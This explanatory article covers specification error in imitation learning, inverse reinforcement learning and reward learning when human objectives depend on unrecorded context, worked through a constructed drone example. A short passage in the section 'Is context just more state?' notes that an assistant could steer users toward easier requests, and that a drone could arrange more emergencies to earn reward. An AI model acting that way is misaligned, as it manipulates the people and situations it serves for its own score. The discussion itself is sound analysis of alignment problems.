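# When the true objective depends on context: specification error in imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and reward learning

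## What does it mean for the true objective to depend on context?

Specification error, in machine learning, is the value that people lose when a system perfectly optimises its training objective instead of their true objective. One common reason the two objectives differ is that what people want from a machine depends on context, which the training objective often leaves out. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical question whose better answer depends on whether the person asking is a doctor. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) describe a kitchen robot that may pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one.

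People who judge such cases without knowing the circumstances tend to disagree. Pitis and colleagues cite a figure that annotators agree on the better of two answers only about 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They attribute the disagreement to questions that don't make clear who is asking or why, though carelessness and differences in taste presumably account for some of it.

### States, actions and rewards

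A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example a drone's position, its remaining charge and the wind speed. An *action* is what the system does in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each possible action. A *reward* is a numerical score for what happened, and a *loss* measures how far off a prediction was. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats rewards and losses as roughly the same thing, except that training pushes rewards up and losses down.

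A policy's results almost always depend partly on chance, so we score it by its *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the result is 8 with probability one in four and 0 otherwise, the expected value is 2. The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

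None of this mentions what the task is for. To bring that in, write the *true objective*, what the people responsible want, as

U(a; c)

where a is an action (or a whole course of action) and c is the *context*, the circumstances that change what people want. The *specified objective*, the reward or loss that training uses, is then

Û(a)

with the context gone. Somebody may have written Û by hand, or an algorithm may have fitted it to human data. Either way it gives one score to an action that deserves different scores on different days.

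Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the formal version. Their model is a function that assigns to each context its own Markov decision process. All of these share the same states and actions, while the rewards and the transition probabilities may differ. A context arrives at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, have a simple picture of it: a player crosses an empty grid towards a goal, and when the goal moves from the right side to the left, the reward for each step flips although the steps themselves work as before. Their notion of context also covers friction, payload and wind, which alter how the world responds to an action. Specification error of the sort at issue needs a context that alters the reward. (The word has a rival use. In *Contextual Decision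 Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) a "context" is whatever the agent observes at each step, which is nearly the reverse of a circumstance that the data leave out.)

### What changes when the context changes

The outcomes people value sometimes depend on the mission. For example, a drone flight that produces sharp photographs but finds no survivor is a success for a mapping job but a failure for a rescue.

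Risk tolerance is different because it can change which plan is better without changing the ranking of outcomes. Suppose plan A delivers 5 parcels for certain, and plan B delivers either 12 parcels or none, with equal chances. Everyone prefers 12 parcels to 5, and 5 to none. A courier firm that cares about its yearly total picks B, which averages 6, but a clinic that cannot get through the day without supplies picks A. One simple way to model this difference is to subtract from each plan's average a penalty proportional to its variance, with the size of the penalty set by the context. With no penalty, B scores 6 and A scores 5. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of variance, B drops to 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and A, which has no variance, stays at 5. It is disputed whether an ordinary reward function can represent such a preference.

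These cases can also be described as having a fixed objective. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe the stove example in roughly this way. The person values safety over efficiency throughout, and the heat changes only how much the robot's distance from the stove matters for safety. This description is fair and useful, because a robot that has learned how heat affects the importance of distance can reuse that knowledge in other tasks. But any objective looks constant if described abstractly enough ("do what the situation calls for"), and under either description, a robot with no reading of the stove's temperature can't tell how much its distance from the stove matters.

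### The true, the specified and the learned objective

Rudner and Toner distinguish between ideal, design and revealed specifications. In their example, the ideal specification is the wish that a robot move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the deployed robot visibly does.

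The ideal corresponds to the true objective and the design to the specified objective. The last item describes behaviour, which is not itself an objective, so its counterpart is the *learned objective*, the goal that the trained system in effect pursues after an imperfect optimiser has worked on a finite amount of data. The learned objective can differ from the specified one because there is too little data, and the resulting loss, the *estimation error*, shrinks as data grow. The specified objective can also differ from the true one, and more data of the same kind may not reduce that difference at all. *Regret* measures the total loss as the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use, both judged by the true objective.

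*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) similarly distinguishes "objective selection" failures in current AI systems from failures of capability and from errors in estimating a proxy. In an objective selection failure, the system could have done the right thing but optimised the wrong objective for the situation.

### Recorded, recoverable and hidden context

How much difficulty context causes depends on what the data contain. The context is *recorded* if the dataset has a column for it. Hallak and colleagues point out that when the number K of recorded contexts is small, one can simply learn K separate models.

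A context can also be *recoverable*, meaning that it has no column of its own in the data but can be computed from other columns. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the exact condition for a learner that watches an expert. If some function g maps the observations of the expert to the identity of the task, then a single policy can compute the task and switch to the right behaviour. Similarly, a website can guess a visitor's age from the pages the visitor opens, which is the case that motivated Hallak and colleagues. However, the system performs worse in each new episode until it has identified the context, so its total regret, measured against an agent that knew the context from the start, grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If episodes are too short, the system never identifies the context.

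*Hidden* context influenced the human's behaviour or judgement but is missing from the data and can't be recovered from it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formalises the idea for human feedback: people judge by a utility u(a, z), where a is the option being judged and z is the hidden context, but the model receives only a. The missing z may be the day of the week, the identity of the annotator, whose tastes differ from other annotators', or the instruction the annotator was following. For example, one part of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic records which answer people judged more helpful, and another part records which they judged less harmful. Merging the parts without keeping the label turns that known instruction into hidden context. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz,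 Hallak and colleagues, 2021) also lists practical causes, such as privacy rules and features that keep changing in a production pipeline.

Context can be missing from the training data or from what the agent observes when it acts, and these are different problems. Tennenholtz and colleagues study an agent that observes the context when it acts but must learn from expert records that omit it. In *When to ASK* (2026), the acting policy may not observe the context, and two contexts can produce the same observation. A policy that acts without knowing the context, called a *context-blind policy*, can be wrong even when its training data were perfect.

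### Four ways to give a machine an objective

In reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, a designer specifies a function that scores what happens. The system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that scored higher. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the method relies on the user to define the reward. If the designer leaves the mission out of the function, more training won't add it.

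Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict a human demonstrator's actions from recorded state-action pairs, without using a reward. Training usually minimises the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a in state s. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the policy can make mistakes in states unlike the recorded ones. It also has no access to anything the demonstrator knew that s omits.

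Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour from the same kind of record. A system can then optimise that reward in situations with no demonstrations. The inference requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's choices follow from what the person wants. Without one, a detour might mean that the pilot prefers the scenery, fears the short route, or made a mistake.

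In reward learning from comparisons, annotators don't perform the task themselves but see two outcomes and say which is better. Developers fit a reward function to many such judgements, then train a policy on it. Rudner and Toner describe an early success in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. Chatbot developers use the same procedure and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

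Both IRL and comparison-based learning commonly assume the *Boltzmann model* of choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it in its general form. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β U(a)), where U(a) is the option's expected utility and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. With only two options, a and b, dividing through by exp(β U(a)) leaves

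P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (U(a) − U(b))))

With β set to 1, which only fixes the units of U, this is the *Bradley-Terry model*. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the utilities. The better option is chosen 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. When the difference is 0, each option is chosen 50% of the time. Preference strength can therefore be inferred from how often each option is chosen, even though the answers contain no numbers. An algorithm fits the model by finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable.

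The model is convenient and has respectable derivations, but it treats human error as noise around the right answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people deviate systematically, such as by overreacting to losses and misjudging small probabilities. The more serious omission for this subject is that the formula leaves out the context, c. Pitis and colleagues add it. In their version, a person compares answers according to a specific intent, which the typed prompt only partially specifies. They also built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some alternative context. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples for that purpose, so they show that reversals are easy to construct, but not how common they are among real users.

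### A drone with two routes and two missions

A small constructed example makes it possible to compare the methods by arithmetic. Its numbers come from no experiment. A drone can take a short, risky route or a long, safe one. Of its missions, 40% are rescues and 60% are surveys. The people responsible value the routes as follows, with the chance of losing the drone already counted in:

| Mission | Share of missions | Short risky route | Long safe route |
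|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Survey | 60% | 0 | 1 |

Human pilots demonstrate the task, and human raters compare routes. Both groups know the mission and always choose the better route for it (infinite β in a Boltzmann model). The dataset omits the mission, so it shows 40% short flights and 60% long flights from the same launch pad in the same weather, and nothing else in it distinguishes the short flights from the long ones.

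The best context-aware policy flies short on rescues and long on surveys:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6

A drone that always flies short gets the rescues right and the surveys wrong:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0

One that always flies long does the opposite:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Choosing between routes at random cannot help a context-blind drone. If it flies short with probability p, its value is 4.0p + 0.6(1 − p), which increases with p. Its best policy is therefore to fly short every time, which has a regret of 0.6, compared with 4.0 for always flying long. The remaining regret is consistent with the general point of Benjamins and colleagues that optimal behaviour across contexts requires information about the context. The example is designed so that most of the value comes from short flights, even though most flights in the record are long.

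### Is context just more state?

Many reinforcement learning researchers would find the notation U(a; c) unnecessary. They would say that including the mission in the state removes the difficulty. Hallak and colleagues themselves call this the "standard solution". *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) states that if the context were observed, the problem would reduce to standard reinforcement learning on the enlarged state (s, c). *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) likewise treats its contextual problem as equivalent to an ordinary one, explicitly assuming that the context is observable.

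A broader claim behind this is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this requires. It starts from preferences over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent such preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: the preferences compare every pair of options, contain no cycles, do not change when the same third option is mixed into both sides, and treat any option ranked between two others as equal to some gamble between those two. The fifth says that adding the same step to the front of two histories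 scales the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. These axioms allow a preference for short routes on rescues and long ones on surveys, provided that the mission appears in the observations. Some researchers hold that a scalar reward can also express attitudes to risk, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this.

The view is mathematically correct. A function of an action and a context is a function of one larger input, and the drone's table is a single, sufficiently detailed reward. The view also works in practice when its conditions hold. The robot of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learned from people's comparisons which elements of the state mattered. It had no labels marking which facts counted as context, though its state already included the heat of the stove. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baseline methods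 to reach equal accuracy.

Folding the context into the state creates a conceptual problem. Actions can change the state, and a system that sums its reward across contexts has an incentive to favour those with higher rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant with a context-sensitive reward might steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. In the drone example, a rescue earns ten times the reward of a survey, so a drone with any influence over its assignments would gain by arranging more emergencies. The original contextual model avoids this problem because the context is set from outside and stays fixed for the episode. When the context is part of the state, the designer has to build in that protection.

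The stronger requirements are on the data. "Context is just state" solves the problem only if the records contain the context or some function can recover it from them. Every context that will occur in use must also occur in the records, as Tennenholtz and colleagues state explicitly. If no pilot in the dataset ever flew a rescue, even a perfectly kept mission column won't help with rescues. Each context also needs enough records, unless the contexts are similar enough that data from one helps with another. Hallak and colleagues criticise the standard solution on this point, because it splits the problem into unconnected pieces and weakens generalisation between them.

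Finally, the policy must receive the context when it acts. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does. Suppose an operator who knows each mission scores every flight correctly from the table, but the drone is never told which mission it is on. Short flights average 4.0 in training and long flights 0.6, so the drone learns to always fly the short route. Although the reward was complete, the drone averages 0.6 less than it would if it knew the mission. If the operator's records also omit the mission, the flights can no longer be scored correctly, and the only training data left is a set of flights, six in ten of which took the long route.

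## Why can more data fail to shrink the error?

Recording another million of the drone's flights in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the share of long flights, but it would not recover the missions. The essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* raises the general question of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would end with a good reward function if it ran forever, and if not, which errors would persist. Answering it requires separating the regret that depends on the amount of data from the regret that doesn't.

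### Splitting the regret

Let V(π) be the value of a policy π under the true objective, averaged over missions. Three policies matter:

- π*, the best policy of all, which knows the mission
- π_spec, the policy that exactly maximises the specified objective
- π_n, the policy that training produces from n records

If an algorithm fits the specified objective to human data, π_spec maximises the version that an unlimited amount of the same data would give. Adding and subtracting V(π_spec) splits the regret:

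V(π*) − V(π_n) = [V(π*) − V(π_spec)] + [V(π_spec) − V(π_n)]

The first bracket is the specification error, and the second is the *learning error*. Only the learning error depends on the sample size n, so with perfect training, the regret converges to the specification error as n grows.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the standard division of learning error into three parts. *Approximation error* arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best function, *estimation error* because the data are finite, and *optimisation error* because the algorithm stops before it finds the best fit to its sample. They call the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argue that it almost never holds in practice, since it fails if even one of these errors is nonzero.

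All three terms measure performance on the specified objective. Maier and colleagues add that even if all three were zero, the gap between that objective and what the developer intended would remain, and that a bound on these terms gives no bound on that gap. They also write each term as zero or positive, but optimisation error can sometimes be negative. The model that best fits a sample isn't always the best on new cases, so stopping training early sometimes improves the result.

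Judged by the true objective, the whole learning error can be negative. Suppose the drone's specified objective scores each route by the share of the raters' comparisons that it wins. The short route scores 0.4 and the long route 0.6, so π_spec always flies long. Its true value is 0.6 against a possible 4.6, which makes the specification error 4.0. Now suppose a bug in training makes the drone fly short one time in ten. Its value is

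0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94

The learning error is 0.6 − 0.94 = −0.34, and the regret is 3.66. Fixing the bug would raise the drone's score but lower its value.

The specification error itself has two parts. Let π_blind be the best policy that doesn't know the mission, which here means always flying short. Then

V(π*) − V(π_spec) = [V(π*) − V(π_blind)] + [V(π_blind) − V(π_spec)]

4.0 = 0.6 + 3.4

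The loss of 0.6 comes from not seeing the context, so no change to the training objective can recover it. The loss of 3.4 arises because the specified objective averages over the context wrongly, giving every comparison equal weight although a wrong route loses 10 on a rescue and 1 on a survey. A different objective could recover all of it without giving the drone more information in flight.

### What a misspecified model converges to

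Reward models are usually fitted by *maximum likelihood*, which means making the recorded answers as probable as possible under the model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The method's classical guarantees assume that the process that produced the data belongs to the family of models under consideration. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked whether the estimate still settles on a limit as data grow when this assumption fails, and whether that limit means anything. White credits the statisticians Berk and Huber with first taking up the question.

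His answer was that the estimate does converge under fairly general conditions, to the member of the family that lies closest to the truth. "Closest" refers to the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If g is the true distribution and f the model's, the divergence is the average, over data drawn from g, of log(g/f). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, has a short derivation. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a model with parameter θ approaches

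E[log f(X | θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g ‖ f_θ)

where both averages run over the true distribution g, and D is the divergence. The term E[log g(X)] doesn't involve θ. Whatever θ maximises the left side must therefore minimise the divergence. The argument needs the closest model to be unique, along with some technical regularity. Shalizi, reviewing a later monograph by White, notes that some kinds of misspecification prevent even this weaker sort of convergence.

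For the drone, a context-blind model of the pilots, who never pick the wrong route, has one parameter, the probability q of a short flight. Averaged over missions, the divergence between the pilots' behaviour and the model is

−0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

This divergence is smallest at q = 0.4, where it is about 0.67. More flights can't lower that minimum, because the model can't represent pilots choosing by mission. Always flying short (q = 1) gives zero probability to six flights in ten, so its divergence is infinite. Yet it is the best context-blind policy, worth 4.0, while flying short 40% of the time is worth 1.96. White's limit is the model's best prediction of what the pilots do, but it can be far from the best policy for the people who sent them.

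White's paper also supplies tests for misspecification, but they would not detect any here. The record contains only routes, and a model with q = 0.4 reproduces the distribution of routes exactly. The misfit appears only when someone matches the flights to their missions, which the record doesn't allow.

A wrong model can sometimes still get the needed quantity right. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which a likelihood of the wrong form still estimates the parameters of an average correctly. The drone's estimate is also robust in a sense, since the share of short flights converges to the true 40%. But the decision requires an average weighted by stakes, which the record doesn't include.

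White's limit depends on g, and so on the mix of data. Collecting data in a different mix can therefore change the answer even when more of the same mix cannot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, is an example. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter that can favour the first response only by suppressing the second. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO favours the first. The second response, which is the best, is then ranked last, and the average reward falls below its starting value. With ten comparisons of each pair, the average reward rises. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives how DPO's result depends on the data in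 general, and concludes that DPO and the two-stage method with a reward model may converge to very different policies.

Later work extended White's analysis from infinite data to finite samples. Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, split a learner's expected log loss into four parts: the loss that even an omniscient predictor would incur, a misspecification part, an estimation part, and a part due to imperfect use of what the learner has stored. The misspecification part remains as the number of samples grows to infinity. In their analysis, it arises because a finite network is fitted to data produced by an infinitely wide one, so a larger network reduces it. Maier and colleagues would call this approximation error. A larger network would not make up for the mission missing from the drone's inputs, because the output of a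 network of any size depends only on its inputs.

A closer match to hidden context appears in Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*. There the outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus noise of variance σ², and the learner is certain, wrongly, that the last feature has no effect. After T examples its average excess loss is at most

(d − 1)/(2T) × (ln T + 1/(dσ²)) + 1/(2dσ²)

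As data grow, every term multiplied by 1/T vanishes, but 1/(2dσ²) remains. With ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, this remaining term is 5. If the learner adds the variance contributed by the ignored feature to its assumed noise variance, the term drops to ½ ln(1 + 1/(dσ²)), or about 1.2. The learner has no more information than before, but its predictions are less confident, and log loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. These results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the error itself stays above zero. Proving that requires a lower bound, which the drone example can supply.

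### Errors that shrink slowly, stay put or grow

More data does help when the context is recorded, though perhaps not quickly. Suppose the drone's data in the constructed example now includes a column for the mission, and a third, rare mission is added. One flight in a thousand carries antivenom, for which the short route is worth 10 and the long route 0. Suppose also that the drone takes the long route on any mission it has never seen. One recorded antivenom flight is enough to correct it, since the pilots always choose well. The chance that n recorded flights include no antivenom flight is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 flights and still 5% after 3,000.

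After n flights, the expected regret per flight is 0.001 × 10 × 0.999ⁿ. After 1,000 flights that is less than 0.004, too little to noticeably change an overall test score, although the expected loss on antivenom flights themselves is 3.7. For any n, the expected regret is highest when the rare context occurs about once in n flights, and it is then roughly 10/(2.72n). So when the frequency of a rare context is unknown, ten times the data reduces the worst-case expected regret only tenfold. Rare contexts can also make up a large share of flights between them. If the work consisted of 1,000 equally common kinds of mission, 37% of flights after the first 1,000 would be of a kind not yet in the record. Similarities between missions can speed up learning a great deal, but only if the drone's model can use them.

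Suppose the mission column is removed again, and the drone flies short as often as the pilots in its sample did. The share of short flights in a random sample averages 0.4 at any sample size, so the drone's expected value stays at 1.96 and its regret at 2.64, whether it has data from one flight or a million. More data only reduces the spread around that average. The standard error of the estimated share is about 5 percentage points with 100 flights and half a point with 10,000. A developer watching the estimate settle could easily mistake this for convergence to the right policy.

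With a slightly different learner, more data makes things worse. Let the drone collect n comparisons from raters who know the mission, with n odd, and always fly whichever route won the majority. Each comparison favours the short route with probability 0.4. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the short route wins more than half of them:

| Comparisons | Chance that the short route wins | Expected value | Learning error | Regret |
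|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.96 | −1.36 | 2.64 |
| 11 | 24.7% | 1.44 | −0.84 | 3.16 |
| 101 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.07 | 3.93 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 4.00 |

The specification error is 4.0 in every row. The learning error is negative at first because the majority in a small sample often differs from the true majority, and in this example that mistake leads the drone to fly the short route, which is the better policy. As the sample grows, the drone more reliably identifies the route that wins more comparisons, and the value it achieves falls by more than two thirds.

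More data increases the error only when the specified objective ranks the options in the wrong order, so that random mistakes on balance favour the better option. If rescues made up 60% of missions instead of 40%, the majority would favour the short route and the same learner would improve with every batch of data. A developer who has only the comparisons can't tell which case applies.

### Two worlds with the same data

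That last claim has a short proof. Call the original example World A. In World B the missions are just as frequent and the raters prefer the same routes, but the stakes are swapped:

| | Short route on a rescue | Long route on a survey | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| World B | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The wrong route is worth 0 in both worlds. The raters always pick the better route for the mission, so in either world they choose the short route in each comparison with probability 0.4. A dataset of any size is therefore equally likely in World A and World B.

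Take any method of turning such data into a context-blind policy, and let p be the probability that the resulting drone flies short, averaged over the datasets it might have received. Since the datasets are equally likely in both worlds, p is the same in both. Compared with the best context-blind policy in each world, the drone's expected regret is

World A: 3.4 × (1 − p)

World B: 5.6 × p

If the two regrets are averaged with weight 5.6/9 on World A and 3.4/9 on World B, the p cancels and the average is 5.6 × 3.4/9, or about 2.12. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so the drone loses 2.12 or more in at least one of the worlds. The best guarantee comes from flying short about 38% of the time, which loses 2.12 in both.

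The proof holds for any n and for a learner of any size or computing power. It applies to the majority learner, which with unlimited data is the best context-blind policy in World B and the worst possible in World A. If we compare against a policy that knows the mission, the best guarantee worsens to 2.64, and the policy that achieves it flies short exactly 40% of the time. Copying the pilots' frequencies is therefore the most cautious policy for a drone that has no idea which mission matters more. But 2.64 is still more than half of the total possible gain in World A.

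Statisticians say that the data do not *identify* the stakes, meaning that even an unlimited amount of data would leave them undetermined. Some failures of identification are harmless. As Liu and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. It also changes the rewards of both routes equally, so it can't affect the choice between them. Swapping the stakes also leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it reverses the best decision.

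### Can richer data or a good prior settle it?

One could fairly object that real data are rarely this poor, partly because raters make mistakes, and their mistakes carry information about stakes. Suppose raters follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. They almost never err on rescues in World A, where the routes differ by 10, but they choose the worse route 27% of the time on surveys, where the routes differ by 1. The short route then wins 56% of comparisons in World A and 29% in World B, so the two datasets are no longer alike, and even a simple majority picks the right policy in each world.

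This fix works because the noise has exactly the assumed form and the mission shares are known. If the shares are unknown, the comparisons can't distinguish the earlier world from one where 77% of missions are rescues worth 1 and 23% are surveys worth 10. The short route wins 56% of comparisons in this world too, but always flying long is worth 2.3 and always flying short only 0.8. A more elaborate behavioural model may again change which two worlds are indistinguishable without eliminating the problem.

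Adding columns to the data is more likely to help than adding noise. Suppose each record includes a clue, such as the caller's identity, that indicates the correct mission nine times in ten, and the drone also has this clue in flight. After a "rescue" clue, 86% of recorded flights took the short route, and after a "survey" clue, 93% took the long one. A drone that follows the majority for each clue has a value of 4.14, compared with 0.6 for one that follows the overall majority. The objection is therefore right about many practical cases, since the context is often at least partly recoverable from large datasets. But the gain here came from adding the clue to the data. Once the drone has learned what the clue predicts, its regret is 0.46, and more flights with the same columns don't reduce it.

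Another reply is that a sensible designer would already know that rescues matter more than mapping, and could rule out World B with a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Jeon and Van Roy's 2024 monograph supports the use of priors by showing that the harm from a mistaken prior fades as data grow, provided it gives nonzero probability to exactly the same possibilities as the correct prior. The penalty is the divergence between the two priors divided by the number of examples.

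Their guarantee concerns predictions of the data, however, and Worlds A and B predict the same data. A learner that starts with 70% probability on World A will still have 70% after a million comparisons, because every comparison is as probable in one world as in the other. Its predictions are perfect, but the comparisons never test its prior. With probability w on World A, always flying short is the better choice if 3.4w exceeds 5.6(1 − w), that is, if w is above 62%. A designer who is surer than that should program the drone to fly short. In World A this recovers the full 3.4, but in World B it loses 5.6 on every flight, and nothing in the record would show the loss. The prior can therefore settle the decision, but only by drawing on the designer's knowledge of the stakes, which had to come from somewhere other than the comparisons.

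### When the objective was right

Some failures that persist with a large dataset come from *misgeneralisation* rather than specification error. The objective was right, but the trained policy extends it wrongly to new situations. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that recognises insects in ordinary photographs but fails when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects. This can happen because many different functions fit a finite training set, and only a few of them match the objective everywhere else.

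To see the difference in the drone example, suppose the reward table is complete and correct, and the drone receives its mission as an input on every flight. Suppose also that all the rescues in training happened to take place at night and all the surveys by day. "Take the short route on rescues" and "take the short route in the dark" then both earn perfect scores in training. If training produces the second policy, the drone will take the long route on its first daytime rescue and earn 0 instead of 10.

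A developer can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad flight with the specified objective. The correct reward table gives the daytime rescue a 0, so anyone monitoring the reward would notice the failure. The vote-counting objective gives a long flight on a rescue 0.6, its highest possible score, so anyone monitoring that score would see no sign of a problem.

Both failures can persist despite more data of the same kind. A million more night rescues won't help the drone distinguish darkness from the mission, and Maier and colleagues expect inputs that trigger misgeneralisation to persist even as models and datasets grow. The remedies differ. A handful of daytime rescues would correct the drone that responds to darkness, since the reward already scores them properly. Adding daytime rescues to a record with no missions or stakes would only produce more votes for the short route, and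 whether they helped would depend on which world the drone was in.

The boundary between limited data and misspecification is not sharp. Maier and colleagues observe that a finite dataset can count as a source of misspecification, because it defines the objective on only some of the possible inputs. On that view, the developer who trained only on night rescues specified the task badly, even with a perfect reward table. Finding out whether the data lacks certain situations or information about the purpose matters more than what the problem is called.

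## What does imitation learning copy when the demonstrator's context is not recorded?

When the context is not recorded, behavioural cloning copies the demonstrators' average behaviour across contexts. In the constructed drone example, the pilots flew short on every rescue and long on every survey, but the record of their flights omits the mission. A drone trained on that record flies short on 40% of rescues and 40% of surveys.

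The averaging comes from the loss. In any recorded state s, the average of −log π(a | s) is lowest when the policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the records. If the demonstrators chose according to a context c that the record omits, that share is

P(a | s) = Σ_c P(c | s) × π_E(a | s, c)

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and P(c | s) is how often context c occurs among the records with state s. The cloned drone's probability of making a short flight is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Of its flights, 16% are short rescues, 36% are long surveys, and the other 48% earn nothing. The average value per flight is therefore 0.16 × 10 + 0.36 × 1 = 1.96.

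If the drone always took the more frequent route, it would agree with the pilots on 60% of flights instead of 52%, but its value would fall to 0.6. Accuracy at predicting the demonstrator is therefore a poor guide to value here.

With continuous controls and a squared-error loss, the clone outputs the average action. If the pilots banked 30 degrees left on rescues and 30 degrees right on surveys, the clone would bank 6 degrees right every time and might hit an obstacle the pilots were steering around.

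### When the mix of missions changes

Suppose floods raise the share of rescues from 40% to 80%. The launch pad and the weather readings look the same as before, so the cloned policy still flies short 40% of the time:

0.8 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 3.32

| Policy | Value at 40% rescues | Value at 80% rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the mission | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Always short | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Clone of the original record | 1.96 | 3.32 |
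| Always long | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The clone's value rises because rescues are worth more, but its regret also rises, from 2.64 to 4.88. Someone watching only the average value would think the drone was doing better. Retraining on flights recorded during the floods would raise the share of short flights to 80% and the value to 6.44. Regret would still be 1.76 per flight, and the drone would be copying the wrong mix again once the floods ended.

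### When does a missing input matter?

Human demonstrators nearly always have information that the machine lacks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which drivers hear but a car with only cameras and lidar cannot detect. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others make imitation fail.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for telling them apart. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The drone example has three arrows:

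- mission → route
- mission → value
- route → value

The test first deletes every arrow that leaves the action, which here removes route → value. It then checks whether some set of the learner's inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the value. Imitation is possible if and only if such a set exists. For the drone, one connection remains, route ← mission → value, and only the mission could block it. The mission isn't one of the drone's inputs, so imitation fails the test.

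Suppose the pilots had chosen their routes by which hangar door was open, and the door had no effect on a route's value. The graph would then have no arrow from the hidden variable to the value, so nothing would connect the route to the value after the deletion, and the clone would achieve the same average value as the pilots. A missing input therefore does harm when it affects both what the demonstrator does and how good the result is.

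Imitation counts as "possible" in this test only if the learner can compute from the data a policy whose rewards have the same distribution as the expert's in every world that fits the diagram. Ordinary cloning qualifies if the learner has all the inputs that the expert used. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the framework to influences that vanish under certain conditions. For example, if every pilot takes the long route in high wind whatever the mission, the mission does not affect the route on windy days, so a drone that measures the wind can safely copy the pilots on those days.

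Zhang and colleagues illustrate a failure with cars filmed from above. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind responds to. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1 and the clone averages 0.5. The tail light in this version is effectively a coin flip that the recorded variables don't predict, so no policy with the same inputs could beat 0.5. The cloned drone, however, earns 1.96 when a drone with the same inputs could earn 4.0. The test does not separate these cases because it determines only whether the learner can match the expert, not how much a learner could earn without seeing the hidden variable.

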